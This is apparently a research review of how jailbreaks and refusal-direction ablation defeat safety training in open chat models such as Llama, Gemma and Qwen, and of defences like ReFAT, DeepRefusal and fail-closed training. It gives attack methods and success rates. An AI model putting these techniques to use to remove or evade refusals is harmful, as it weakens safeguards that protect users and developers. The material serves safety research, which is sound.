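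In Llama 3.1 8B, LOCA restored refusal with an average of six to eight changes in the early layers. In Gemma 3 27B, it worked reliably only from about layer 36, where it needed nine changes. Two earlier methods usually failed even after 20 changes, because they averaged over tokens and chose all their features at once. Arditi and colleagues steered every token of a prompt, which could mean 50 to 200 tokens.

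In Llama's early layers, LOCA mostly changed tokens in the user's request. By the middle layers, it tended to change punctuation in the request and the template tokens after it. This fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that the refusal signal forms at the end of the prompt.

Kumar and Ahuja examined a jailbreak template that tells Llama it is in developer mode. They restored the refusal with two changes at layer 11, strengthening a feature that responds to harmful requests and weakening one that responds to harmless requests for code. The jailbreak apparently suppressed a sign of harm and added a sign of harmlessness. But an explanation at layer 3 took five changes, and the last one restored refusal by strengthening a feature associated with harmless questions. The researchers think they probably misread that feature.

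A jailbreak prompt may be far from the refusal boundary even though a few changes are enough to restore refusal. Each change can be large, and LOCA selects the most effective one from 12.5 million candidates for a prompt of 100 tokens with 125,000 features per token. Other sets of changes might also restore refusal, and the jailbreak may have altered much else. LOCA also counts a refusal as restored when the first token matches, and Kumar and Ahuja report cases where this is misleading.

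How the features are selected matters. *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs* (2026) examined four successful attacks and set to zero the three features that had increased most under each one, but this did not restore refusal in any of the four cases. LOCA selects features by their estimated effect on the reply, so the two results are compatible if the features that a jailbreak changes most are often not the ones that determine whether the model refuses.

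### Refusal-escape directions

The experiments so far describe how jailbreaks move activations, but not why safety training still allows these movements. *Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable* (Chen, Liu and Cao, 2026) offers a mathematical explanation. It treats the change from a harmful prompt to its jailbreak version as a continuous path through the space of input embeddings.

At each point X on the path, the theory uses two sets of directions. U(X) contains the input directions that change how the model interprets the request's harmful meaning. Y is a direction in the final hidden state that separates answering from refusing. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of the final state with respect to the input. Then Jᵀ Y is the input direction that changes the model's tendency to answer fastest, and the refusal-escape direction is what remains after removing the part that lies in U:

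R(X) = Jᵀ Y − (the part of Jᵀ Y that lies in U(X))

R is what remains of the refusal score's gradient after removing the component along harmful meaning. A small step along R changes the model's tendency to answer but leaves the harmful meaning unchanged, at least to first order. For example, suppose a model's refusal score is 3u + v, where u measures harmful meaning and v measures tone. The gradient is (3, 1), so R is (0, 1), and an attacker can lower the score by changing only the tone. R would be zero only if tone had no effect on refusal.

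The theory then traces the escape direction back through the network. Let R_t be the escape direction as it appears before layer t:

R_t = B_t + J_tᵀ R_{t+1}

B_t is leakage, the effect of anything other than harmful meaning on how strongly the harm signal influences refusal at that layer. J_tᵀ carries the contributions of later layers back to that layer. The terminal source, at the end of the network, is the part of Y that the harm signal does not account for. Other properties of the prompt can affect refusal directly through it.

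Chen and colleagues divide the leakage among attention, MLPs, normalisation and the residual connections that add each layer's output to its input. Training cannot directly adjust the contributions from normalisation, the residual connections or the terminal source, so the attention layers and MLPs would have to cancel or block them while still producing useful answers to harmless requests.

These two demands lead to the safety–utility trade-off. The proof assumes that the relevant quantities are real-analytic, meaning smooth enough that their values on any small part of a connected region determine their values throughout it. Cancelling every escape direction on a region of harmful inputs therefore also fixes what the attention layers and MLPs must do on harmless inputs. If useful answers to harmless inputs require different behavior from those layers, no setting of the model's parameters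 can meet both demands exactly.

This result has limited practical force because it concerns only exact equality. No analytic function can equal 0 on one interval and 1 on another, but a steep one can come as close as we like. The logistic function σ(10(x − 5)) stays below 0.00005 for x up to 4 and above 0.9999 from x = 6. By analogy, a network might make its escape directions negligible on harmful inputs and still answer harmless ones well, though this might require a sharper boundary between them. The theorem gives no lower bound on the size of the escape directions. A nonzero escape direction also doesn't determine the margin, because the slope may be too gentle for any realistic prompt to reach the boundary.

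The theory also assumes that a well-defined set of directions encodes the model's interpretation of harm, that harmful and harmless inputs lie in one connected region, and that useful answers require something different from what cancellation requires.

Chen and colleagues tested the theory on five models and five attacks, with 100 pairs of refused and jailbroken prompts for each combination. They padded the harmful prompt with zero vectors to match the jailbreak's length, then moved in a straight line from one to the other. In many cases, a judge rated the reply as a successful jailbreak within the first 5% of the path. This figure may understate the margin, because the first layer rescales each token's vector before processing it, so an added token at 5% of its full magnitude can have much more than 5% of its full effect.

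Almost all of the local change toward answering came from the escape direction, and the terminal source contributed most consistently. The first finding follows largely from the team's choice to represent harmful meaning by one fixed direction, the one to which the answer-or-refuse signal was most sensitive at the original request. That direction has no component in the padded positions, where much of the movement takes place, so any effect of the added tokens automatically counts as preserving the harmful meaning. An independent measure of harm, such as the reply-inversion test, would show whether the model's interpretation stayed the same along the path.

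### Transfer between models and unfamiliar prompts

Some jailbreaks made for one model also work on others, which would be surprising if the weak spots in each model's refusal boundary were accidents specific to that model. In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) tested 33 jailbreak strategies on 313 harmful requests across 20 models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They sampled ten replies to each prompt and defined a jailbreak's strength as its average harmfulness score.

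One study compared pairs of models by finding the 100 nearest neighbours of each of 10,000 harmless instructions in each model's activation space. The similarity score is the number of neighbour pairs found in both models divided by the number found in either. When two models were very similar, a jailbreak's strength on one was always a good predictor of its success on the other. When they were dissimilar, it was sometimes a good predictor and sometimes a poor one.

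The team then trained three models to imitate other models' replies to harmless instructions, which made them more similar to the models they imitated. The largest increase in similarity was from 0.28 to 0.42. Jailbreaks that were strong on the imitating model then worked better on the model it imitated. The training data included none of the other models' responses to harmful requests, so the increase in transfer came from similarity in how the models handled ordinary text.

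Margins may explain why jailbreak suffixes transfer unevenly between models. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues found that suffixes made for Llama 3.2 1B, the harder model to jailbreak, worked better on Qwen2.5 3B than Qwen's did on Llama. A suffix must push a request far to jailbreak a model with large margins, and if much of that push carries over, it will be more than enough for a model with small margins.

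Two accounts of jailbreaks predict that they will transfer between models that represent prompts in similar ways. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt proposed in 2023 that safety training often fails to generalise to kinds of prompt it did not cover, even though the model can understand them. Angell and colleagues present their results as evidence against that simpler account, and argue that the problem lies deeper, in how models represent text. But two models with similar representations would probably also generalise their safety training in similar ways and miss the same unfamiliar prompts.

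The generalisation account is also compatible with the geometric one, since it explains why training left some positions undefended, while the geometric account describes which positions those are. The separate regions that jailbreak prompts occupied on Gao and colleagues' maps look like places that safety training did not reach. But unfamiliar wording alone is rarely enough to avoid a refusal. In Kirch and colleagues' tests on Llama 3.1 8B, the median success rate of the jailbreak methods was 4%, and the best method reached 40%. Developers may have trained against some of these methods, but many strange prompts evidently still fall on the refusing side of the boundary.

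## How refusal training concentrates the refusal signal

Models refuse requests involving fraud, weapons, hate speech and much else, which have little in common except that they are harmful. Yet in many chat models, ablating one direction removes most of the refusals. A common harm signal cannot fully explain this, because a model can represent a request as harmful and still answer it. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, looks for the cause in the training data, where refusals of very different requests nearly all begin the same way. Labunets builds on two studies from 2024, which found that safety training mostly changes the first few words of replies and makes only a small, specialised change to a model's weights.

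### Training that acts on the first few words

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) measured how uniform refusals are. On 330 harmful instructions, the chat version of Llama 2 7B began 96.1% of its replies with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and Gemma 7B began 96.7% with "I am unable".

They then tested the base versions of Llama 2 and Gemma, which have had no safety training. These models gave harmful replies to 69% and 85% of the instructions. When the team started each reply with the first words of a refusal, the rates fell to between 1% and 16%, depending on the words. Base models have learned from ordinary text that "I cannot" rarely comes before detailed directions, so safety training can succeed by changing only the opening of a reply.

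To see whether real safety training takes this shortcut, Qi and colleagues compared the predictions of chat and base models at each token of a harmful answer. The predictions differed much more over the first few tokens than later on. The researchers call this shallow safety alignment and trace it to the training examples, since people who write example refusals do not begin with harmful instructions and then stop. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model on its own replies, rarely helps, because a model that opens with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening to recover from.

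*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) gives a further reason for this concentration. If a model assigns probability p to the correct next token, the training signal on that token's score is proportional to 1 − p, which is 0.98 for an opening with a probability of 2%. Once a refusal has begun, the base model assigns higher probabilities to the tokens that follow, so the training signal on them is weaker. In two Llama base models, the average probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions.

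Their theorem assumes that this probability approaches 1, but they describe values around 0.5 as high for ordinary text. At 0.5, the signal is about half as strong as at the opening, and a refusal can have hundreds of later tokens, so weak signals cannot fully explain the concentration. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) adds that early tokens influence every later prediction, so the parameters behind them receive training signals from many positions.

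Qi and colleagues also tested a remedy. They trained Llama 2 on 256 examples in which a reply sometimes began with harmful text and then switched to a refusal. This training reduced the attack success rate from 57.0% to 4.5% when an attacker supplied the first 40 tokens of a harmful reply, and from 65.6% to 19.0% on one benchmark when the attack added an optimised suffix to the request. The quality of ordinary replies fell only slightly.

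*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that training in stages suppressed unsafe tokens about three times as strongly in total as standard preference training, and that most of this advantage persisted between tokens 20 and 100. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) shows that models still detect harm deep into a reply, although the signal is clearest when the template tokens that normally open the model's turn are inserted there. But *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes the safety training of current models as shallow.

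How far the effects of safety training extend into a reply is a separate question from how many directions control refusal, but the two are related. The model computes the first token of its reply from the activation at the last token of the template. If training mostly changes that first token, much of its effect must pass through that single activation.

### A small change to the weights

*What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (Jain, Lubana and colleagues, 2024) studied how safety training changes a model's weights, mainly using small transformers trained on an artificial language. Each instruction in this language combined a task with some text, and certain combinations counted as unsafe. During safety training, the model learned to answer every unsafe instruction with the same "null" token.

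They then subtracted the weights of an MLP layer before safety training from its weights afterwards:

ΔW = W_after − W_before

ΔW, the change that training made to the original matrix, affected unsafe inputs much more than safe ones. Its outputs were mostly in directions that the original matrix could not produce, which gave unsafe inputs a new component and separated them into their own cluster. Adding more of ΔW than training had made the models refuse more reliably and barely affected safe inputs.

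Training also changed the shape of the unsafe cluster, so that one direction accounted for about 62% of the variance among unsafe activations, compared with 12% among safe ones. A shift shared by all unsafe inputs would not change the variance, so training moved their activations by different amounts along that direction. The models' top scores also became less sensitive to small changes in unsafe inputs, which fits the flat stretches that other experiments found away from boundaries.

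Jain and colleagues explained jailbreaks the same way. Successful attacks produced activations similar to those of safe inputs, so ΔW hardly affected them. The team also found separate safe and unsafe clusters in Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. The Llama evidence is less specific to safety training, because they compared base models with chat models, which had also received other training.

Every refusal in the artificial language was the same null token, so the dominant direction could come from safety training in general or from the uniform replies. Separating the two requires varying the refusals.

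A concentrated change may still be hard to protect. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) cites earlier work in which freezing the parameters most important for safety did not keep models safe during later fine-tuning.

### Why identical openings push activations the same way

Labunets starts with the loss function used to train models on example replies. Let h be the last layer's activation at the end of the prompt, w_t the output vector that gives token t its score, and p_t the probability the model assigns to t. If the example refusal begins with token r, the cross-entropy loss for that token is

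loss = −ln p_r

Its gradient with respect to h is

∇loss = (sum of p_t w_t over all tokens t) − w_r

Training reduces the loss by moving against the gradient, so it pushes h toward w_r and away from the average output vector of the tokens the model currently predicts.

Suppose one request is about fraud and another about explosives, and both example refusals begin with "I". Then w_r is the same for both. The other term depends on what the model would otherwise have output, but unless it cancels w_r, the two pushes will be similar. Training on thousands of requests about unrelated topics can therefore push activations in nearly the same direction.

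There is some evidence that refusal directions resemble output vectors. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) examined a direction that separates declining to answer from answering wrongly in Qwen3 1.7B. When this direction was converted into token scores, forms of "as", the word that began the model's usual hedge, scored highly.

However, this direction came from the last layer, where any direction that predicts the next word should look like this. It also concerned questions the model could not answer rather than harmful requests.

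### The stable rank of refusal openings

To measure how far the pushes agree, Labunets uses stable rank, which estimates how many directions carry most of a matrix's weight. For a matrix M, it is the squared Frobenius norm (the sum of all squared entries) divided by the squared largest singular value:

sr(M) = ‖M‖_F² / σ₁²

Now build a matrix E with one row for each example refusal and one column for each token in the vocabulary. Each row has a 1 in the column of the refusal's first token and zeros elsewhere. With N refusals, the squared entries add up to N. Multiplying E by its transpose gives a diagonal matrix, EᵀE, whose entries count how often each token comes first. The squared largest singular value is therefore the count of the commonest opening, so

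sr(E) = N / (count of the commonest opening) = 1 / (share of the commonest opening)

If 80 of 100 refusals begin with the same token, the stable rank is 100/80, or 1.25, even if the other 20 all begin with different tokens. If ten opening tokens are equally common, the stable rank is 10.

Only the first token counts, so "I cannot", "I apologize" and "I am unable" count as the same opening. If Llama 2's training refusals were as uniform as the replies Qi and colleagues collected, their stable rank would be at most 1/0.961, or about 1.04. In Jain and colleagues' artificial language, the stable rank was exactly 1.

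The lemma describes the training targets, which are several steps removed from the activations in the middle of the network. The gradient also depends on the model's predictions and output vectors, and it passes back through the layers. Labunets proves a bound for an idealised case in which every example passes through the same matrix. If that matrix stretches some directions at most κ times as much as others, the stable rank can rise or fall by a factor of at most κ². With κ = 2 at each of eight layers, the bound allows a factor of 65,536, so experiments are needed to show whether varied openings still matter in the middle layers.

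### Comparing training updates with the refusal direction

The experiments used OLMo 2 1B, an Allen Institute for AI model with 16 layers and 2,048-dimensional activations. In one test, Labunets paired the same 80 harmful prompts with refusals that used between one and sixteen different openings. More openings gave gradients with a higher stable rank. The stable rank roughly doubled between the last layer and layer 7, so the variety persisted as the gradients passed back through the network.

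Gradients are only signals for change, so Labunets also measured how activations moved. For each prompt, Labunets took one tiny training step on the first token of a reply, recorded the change in the activation, and restored the weights. The average change pointed along the refusal direction when the reply was a refusal, and the opposite way when it was a compliant answer or random English words.

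Random words had the same effect even though they have nothing to do with compliance, which suggests that this axis partly separates the usual refusal opening from any other opening.

Labunets then compared these changes with the refusal residuals, the differences between each harmful prompt's activation and the average activation for harmless prompts. Both had stable ranks of about 1 to 3 across sets of 60 prompts, so most of the movement lay in a few directions. At layer 7, the main direction of the changes had an average cosine of 0.56 with the refusal direction, which is far above chance but still means the two were about 56 degrees apart.

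These results show that refusal training and the refusal direction are related, but not which one produced the other. Labunets applied the training steps to a finished model, whose weights already route refusals through the refusal direction. Any update that changes the opening of the response might act through that direction, even if the direction originally formed for another reason.

Evidence from other languages also suggests that the opening words of refusals are only part of the explanation. German and Chinese refusals begin with different tokens from English ones, yet *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* found that ablating a refusal direction extracted from one language removed refusals in others. The direction in the middle layers therefore seems to represent something more general than a particular first word.

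### When the direction appears during training

Labunets looked for when the direction starts to control refusal, using versions of OLMo 2 1B that the Allen Institute released from several stages of training. The base model rarely refused any of 60 harmful prompts, and ablating the direction had almost no effect. After supervised fine-tuning on example replies, the model refused nearly all of them, and ablation removed some of these refusals. Ablation removed many more after the next stage, preference training, and in the later reinforcement-learning checkpoints.

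*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li et al., 2025) reports a similar contrast between two models based on Llama 3.1 8B. Ablation reduced the refusal rate on harmful requests from 99% to 79% in a model trained only with supervised fine-tuning, and from 98% to 1% in Meta's finished chat model. The two models come from different developers and were trained on different data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the later training stages.

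Du and colleagues also give better evidence that training largely creates the refusal direction. The base model's refusal direction had a very low cosine similarity with the chat model's, and ablating the base model's direction from the chat model left refusals at 95%. By contrast, the direction that separates true from false statements was much the same before and after training. However, the base model already had a direction that could induce refusal. Adding it raised the base model's refusals of harmless requests from 1% to 59%.

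The OLMo checkpoints also show that stable rank cannot fully explain how effective ablation is. From supervised fine-tuning onward, the refusal directions were closely aligned and the stable ranks largely overlapped, yet ablation became much more effective. Later training may have made refusals depend more heavily on a direction that already existed.

### Fine-tuning with varied openings

The most direct test of the theory changes the openings and then measures how well refusal survives ablation. Labunets took 40 harmless chemistry questions and trained separate copies of OLMo to refuse them, using 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 openings in nearly equal numbers. By the lemma, the stable ranks of the targets were 1, 4, 8, 10 and 13.3. (40 questions don't divide evenly among 16 openings, so the most common appeared three times.) To compare the copies fairly, Labunets used each copy's first checkpoint that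 refused at least 60% of the questions.

With more openings, the refusal residuals had a higher stable rank, especially in the middle and late layers, and ablation removed fewer refusals. Across training, ablation lowered the refusal rate by at most 55 percentage points with 8 openings and 37.5 points with 16, a difference of 7 refusals on 40 questions.

A related test without any training gave a weaker result. Labunets selected groups of harmful prompts whose example refusals had more or fewer distinct openings. Groups with more openings had higher stable ranks and were slightly less vulnerable to ablation. But the groups contained different prompts, so their topics may also have affected the result.

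The fine-tuning experiment avoids this problem by keeping the questions fixed, but it started from a model that had already been trained to refuse. Refusals with familiar openings may have reused the existing refusal direction, while unusual openings required the model to learn something new. Training a base model from scratch would distinguish this explanation from the one based on stable rank. The effect of ablation also peaked early and declined with further training, whereas the released OLMo model remained highly vulnerable to ablation after much more training. A short run on 40 questions may therefore be a poor guide to how refusal develops in practice.

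Labunets acknowledges that the study covers one small model family, small sets of English prompts and one kind of attack. The theory covers the first token of supervised examples and does not directly apply to preference training or reinforcement learning. Ablating several directions might also undo much of the benefit, since varied openings could just increase the number of directions an attacker has to remove.

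### Longer refusals and other training methods

An earlier experiment on three other models also made refusals less uniform, with a much larger effect. Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, trained models on 4,289 extended refusals. Each gave a neutral overview of the topic, then a refusal, then an ethical reason for refusing. The table shows the share of 550 harmful questions that the models refused, according to an automatic judge.

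| Model | Ordinary refusals | Ordinary refusals, after ablation | Extended refusals | Extended refusals, after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 100% | 20.7% | 100% | 92.7% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 93.1% | 15.1% | 100% | 90.9% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 93.8% | 13.6% | 100% | 96.7% |

These results fit Labunets's theory, because an overview of email fraud and an overview of explosives will usually begin with different words. But the extended refusals also differed in length and content, so the openings may not explain the results. The judge classified replies as safe or unsafe, so it could count a harmless overview with no refusal as a refusal. Because the refusal comes later in the reply, a direction computed at the end of the prompt may miss the position that determines whether the model refuses.

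The distances in Llama 2 do not support Abu Shairah and colleagues' explanation that extended refusals keep harmful and harmless activations apart after ablation. After ablation, the average harmful and harmless activations were 83 units apart in the ordinary model, which refused 21% of the questions, but only 61 units apart in the model with extended refusals, which refused 93%.

The training method can also change how concentrated the refusal signal is. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* compares training on ordinary supervised examples, training on examples that reason about a request before the safety decision, and preference training. In Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, the refusal direction was strongest in the middle-to-late layers after ordinary supervised training and preference training. After training with reasoning, it strengthened gradually across the layers with no sharp peak. This may be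 because replies that begin with reasoning don't have to open with a stock refusal, but the experiment did not test that explanation.

A signal spread over many layers can still lie along one direction, so these results do not show that reasoning increased the number of directions. The models with the more even spread were also not the most resistant to jailbreaks. On 420 harmful prompts, most disguised by some kind of attack, Llama's attack success rate was 34.3% after training on ordinary examples, 6.7% after training with reasoning and 1.2% after preference training. Preference training used a different mix of prompts, which may account for some of its advantage. Still, the low rate suggests that a model can resist prompt-based attacks even when its refusal signal is concentrated in a few layers.

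## Training refusal to survive the loss of its main directions

In Labunets's experiments, refusals became harder to ablate when the training examples began in more varied ways. A more direct approach is to disturb a model's activations during training and teach it to refuse anyway. The disturbance can be a limited push toward compliance, which should widen the margin around harmful requests, or the deletion of the refusal direction, which should force the model to learn another way to refuse.

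### Worst-case pushes of limited size

Latent adversarial training applies to activations what earlier researchers did with images, which was to train a network on the small changes most likely to fool it. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, alternate between two optimisations. Let h be the activations for a harmful prompt, and let L be a loss that is low when the model is likely to give a particular reply. The first step searches for the push δ that makes a harmful reply most likely:

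δ* = the δ that minimises L(harmful reply, given h + δ), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The second step adjusts the model's parameters θ so that it refuses despite that push:

minimise over θ: L(refusal, given h + δ*)

They pushed the activations of the prompt's tokens at layers 8, 16, 24 and 30, with a separate limit ε at each layer.

If a model refuses under every push of length ε or less at some layer, its margin at that layer is at least ε in every direction. Training only approximates this condition, because the search for the worst push may miss it and covers only the training prompts.

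In Llama 3 8B, the method lowered the success rate of every attack that still worked after ordinary refusal training. The rate fell from 14.3% to 3.3% for prompts rewritten by another model, from 3.9% to 0.9% for optimised suffixes, and from 13.5% to 6.8% for prefilling, in which the attacker supplies the first words of a harmful reply. The MMLU score was about 2.6 points lower. Sheshadri and colleagues also perturbed the token embeddings in these runs, so the gains may not come only from the deeper layers.

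A wider margin does not guarantee that refusal survives ablation. In the earlier example where a model refuses when a + b exceeds 5, a harmful request at (4, 4) lies 2.1 units from the boundary. Training with ε = 2 would have nothing to correct for this request, because no push of that length crosses the boundary. But ablating a moves the request 4 units, to (0, 4), and the model complies.

*Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) found that latent adversarial training did not protect refusal against the loss of its main direction. After the researchers ablated each model's own refusal direction, the model with latent adversarial training refused 16.9% of harmful requests, compared with 20.4% for the model with ordinary safety fine-tuning and 38.1% for the model with standard adversarial training.

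### Removing the refusal direction during training

Refusal feature adversarial training, or ReFAT, deletes the refusal direction from the model's activations during training instead of searching for an adversarial perturbation. Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, based it on an experiment with successful jailbreaks from four attack methods. When they reset the component along the refusal direction to its average for plain harmful requests, the attacks mostly stopped working. This supports the idea that jailbreaks weaken the refusal signal. But adding enough of that signal makes a model refuse harmless requests too, so the result does not prove that the attacks worked only by weakening it.

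They also argue that deleting the direction approximates the worst possible push. Their evidence is that refusal directions from the last few layers did more damage than nearly all of 99 random directions of the same length. This is a weak test, because random directions overlap very little with any direction that affects refusal.

ReFAT trains on harmful requests paired with refusals and harmless requests paired with helpful answers. With probability p, it removes the refusal direction while the model processes a harmful request:

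loss = −p ln P(refusal, direction removed) − (1 − p) ln P(refusal) − ln P(helpful answer)

Yu and colleagues recomputed the direction every four training steps from 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests, because it changes as the parameters change. The finished model runs without ablation. The table gives attack success rates for Llama 3 8B.

| Attack | No defence | Latent adversarial training | ReFAT |
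|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised suffixes | 27.1% | 9.1% | 13.3% |
| Rewriting by another model | 29.9% | 20.7% | 11.5% |
| Refusal direction removed | 53.3% | 45.0% | 10.4% |

ReFAT had its clearest advantage over latent adversarial training against the intervention that ReFAT uses in training. Against prompts, each method did better on one attack. ReFAT needed much less compute, at about 1.5 forward passes per training step compared with 11 for latent adversarial training.

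Removing the refusal direction often made the ReFAT model open in a playful tone, but it then declined the request. Some suffix attacks succeeded by getting the model to respond in Italian or slang. Yu and colleagues computed the direction from standard instructions, and they suggest using more varied ones.

DeepRefusal, from Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, computes one refusal direction before training and removes it at random places. Let Q be a random switch for each layer and M another for each token at that layer, both equal to 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise:

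h → h − Q M (r̂ · h) r̂

With p = 0.5, DeepRefusal removes the direction from a given layer and token about a quarter of the time. Like Qi and colleagues, it also trains on replies that begin with 20 to 25 tokens of harmful text followed by a refusal.

| Removal probability p | Harmful compliance after removing the direction | Borderline harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.7% | 20.0% |
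| 0.1 | 79.7% | 22.0% |
| 0.3 | 73.5% | 23.5% |
| 0.5 | 3.3% | 28.5% |
| 0.7 | 0.0% | 40.5% |
| 1 | 0.0% | 49.5% |

In these results for Llama 3 8B, there is almost no benefit up to p = 0.3 and near-complete protection from p = 0.5. This is probably because the model can still use the direction wherever it remains, or write it back at a later layer, when removal is rare, but can't do so reliably when removal is frequent. Frequent removal also makes the model refuse more harmless requests.

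Xie and colleagues also trained a version without the harmful openings. Removing the direction from that model led to no harmful compliance, but prefilling succeeded 83.7% of the time. A model can therefore refuse without its main direction and still usually fail to recover once a harmful reply has begun.

ReFAT and DeepRefusal both require the model to have an alternative to its main refusal direction. Neither method records the alternatives it creates or tests whether the model comes to depend on just one of them.

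### The fail-closed training loop

Coalson and Hong explicitly aim to create several alternative refusal directions. They borrow the term "fail-closed" from systems that deny access when a part breaks. They call current chat models fail-open because suppressing one direction, as the jailbreaks they measured tended to do, can be enough to get a harmful answer.

Their training repeats three steps:

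1. Find a refusal direction in the current model, using the gradient search by Wollschläger and colleagues with the difference in means as its starting point.
2. Add it to a list of all the directions found so far, and build an operation that removes every direction on the list.
3. Fine-tune the model to refuse harmful requests while that operation is active at every layer and token.

If the columns of Q are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the directions on the list, the operation is

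h → h − Q Qᵀ h

If a model comes to rely on a second direction in one round, the next round removes both the first and the second, so the model has to learn a third way to refuse. The directions are removed only during training, so the finished model can use everything it has learned.

The fine-tuning combines two losses. The safety loss is low when the model gives the intended refusal with the directions removed. The utility loss applies to harmless requests, with nothing removed, and keeps the model's predictions close to those of the original:

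L_safe = −sum of ln P(next refusal token, directions removed)

L_util = sum of KL(original predictions ‖ new predictions)

total loss = L_safe + λ L_util

KL divergence is zero when two sets of predictions are identical and increases as they become more different. Coalson and Hong set λ to 1. Without the utility loss, Gemma 2 2B complied with only 40.8% of harmless requests.

The safety data were 5,000 harmful prompts from a dataset built for circuit breakers, a defence that diverts harmful activations. The utility data were 4,500 everyday Alpaca instructions and 200 harmless XSTest prompts that resemble harmful ones. For most models, the original model wrote all the replies, and a phrase filter discarded refusals of harmless prompts and compliant replies to harmful ones. Using Llama 3's replies for every model would have taught the others its style along with the refusals. In a test on Gemma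 2 2B, training on self-written replies gave an attack success rate 46.8% lower than training on Llama 3's.

They ran ten rounds on each model and kept the version that best resisted attacks on 50 held-out prompts. In Gemma 2 2B, attack success fell until about the seventh round.

### Results on six attacks and five models

The six attacks were optimised suffixes, evolved templates, rewriting by another model, jailbreak templates collected online, persuasive rewording and scrambled word order. The table shows average success over all six and compliance on 50 harmless XSTest prompts.

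| Model | Attack success before | Attack success after | XSTest compliance before | XSTest compliance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 14.2% | 1.0% | 72% | 46% |
| Llama 3 8B | 10.9% | 0.5% | 98% | 92% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 40.9% | 1.1% | 98% | 88% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 47.5% | 4.6% | 100% | 76% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 28.5% | 1.1% | 94% | 96% |

The attack success rate averaged 1.6% across models, the lowest of the methods tested. Compliance with harmless prompts averaged 88.5%, combining about 97% on everyday instructions with about 80% on XSTest, so the harmless requests refused were mainly those near the boundary.

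Latent adversarial training had an attack success rate of 2.1%, which was not statistically significantly different from fail-closed training's 1.6%, but it complied with only 77.6% of harmless prompts. The evidence is therefore stronger that fail-closed training causes fewer wrongful refusals than that it blocks more attacks.

Some attacks remained effective. Scrambling the word order succeeded 21.5% of the time on Gemma 2 9B, down from 82%. When an attacker tried up to 7,200 random variations of each request, success fell from 98% to 14% on Llama 2 and from 82% to 12% on Gemma 2 2B. Prefilling succeeded between 83.5% and 87.5% of the time on Llama 3, which had the best average against the six main attacks. The training loop included no replies that began harmfully and then switched to a refusal.

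### Are the new directions independent?

Coalson and Hong added each of the ten directions from Llama 3 8B separately to harmless requests. Compliance fell below 80% for five of the ten, and below 10% for three. Removing all ten together raised compliance with harmful requests only from 0% to 1%.

For comparison, they trained another copy to refuse with only the newest direction removed in each round. Five of its directions also cut compliance below 80% when added, but removing its ten directions one after another raised harmful compliance from 0% to 97%. The two models differed little when directions were added, but removing directions separated them completely. A model can therefore have many directions that each induce refusal and still depend on them collectively to refuse.

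The removal result is strong evidence that the loop teaches the model to refuse without the directions it removes, but not that the ten directions can substitute for one another. The last round trained the model to refuse without any of the ten, so the remaining refusals must come from something else. Five of the ten were also nearly absent from the model's activations on harmful requests. Coalson and Hong suggest that later rounds may have taught the model nonlinear ways to refuse, which a search for directions would miss.

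The five directions that were present behaved more as intended. Jailbreaks weakened them unevenly, by 10% to 58%. Evolved templates and rewriting by another model suppressed the first two by more than half but the next three by only 25% to 45%, so some signal remained.

A harder test is to search the finished model for a new direction and remove that. In the fail-closed Llama 3 model, removing the difference in means caused no harmful compliance, but removing a direction found by gradient search caused 17%. Refusal training on replies with harmful openings did almost as well, at 2% and 16%, without deliberately adding directions. But that model answered only 26% of the XSTest prompts, compared with 92% for the fail-closed model, so it may be hard to ablate because it refuses nearly everything suspicious, not because it has redundant directions.

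In Gemma 2 9B, by contrast, one direction was clearly a point of failure. The same refusal training left the model's XSTest compliance at 100%, and attacks that scrambled word order still succeeded 82% of the time. Scrambling suppressed the refusal direction by 96.4%. Restoring that direction cut the attack's success rate to zero, while adding a random vector of the same length left it at 80%.

Coalson and Hong also disabled neurons that mattered for refusals but not for ordinary replies. Three of the four original models then complied with at least 85% of harmful requests while losing less than 8% of their accuracy on general tests. The fail-closed models lost about 19% of their accuracy before any of them passed 85% compliance. Their refusals seem to share more of the network with other abilities.

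### One defence, several success rates

Three of these papers report harmful compliance rates after removing refusal directions from defended versions of Llama 3 8B. The rates differ so much that the ranking of the defences depends on the paper.

| Defence | Yu and colleagues | Xie and colleagues | Coalson and Hong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 92.5% | 92.0% |
| Refusal training with harmful openings | not tested | 77.7% | 2.0% |
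| Latent adversarial training | 45.0% | 91.0% | 51.5% |
| ReFAT or a variant of it | 10.4% | 75.8% | not tested |
| DeepRefusal | not tested | 0.2% | 16.0% |

The results vary partly because the attacks differ. Yu and colleagues reset the refusal component to its average on harmless prompts, while the other columns use ordinary ablation. They also averaged the verdicts of three judges. The defended models differ too, because the teams trained some of them separately. The 75.8% is for a version of DeepRefusal that recomputes its direction during training, as ReFAT does, not for ReFAT itself. Coalson and Hong left ReFAT out because they could not reliably reproduce its published results.

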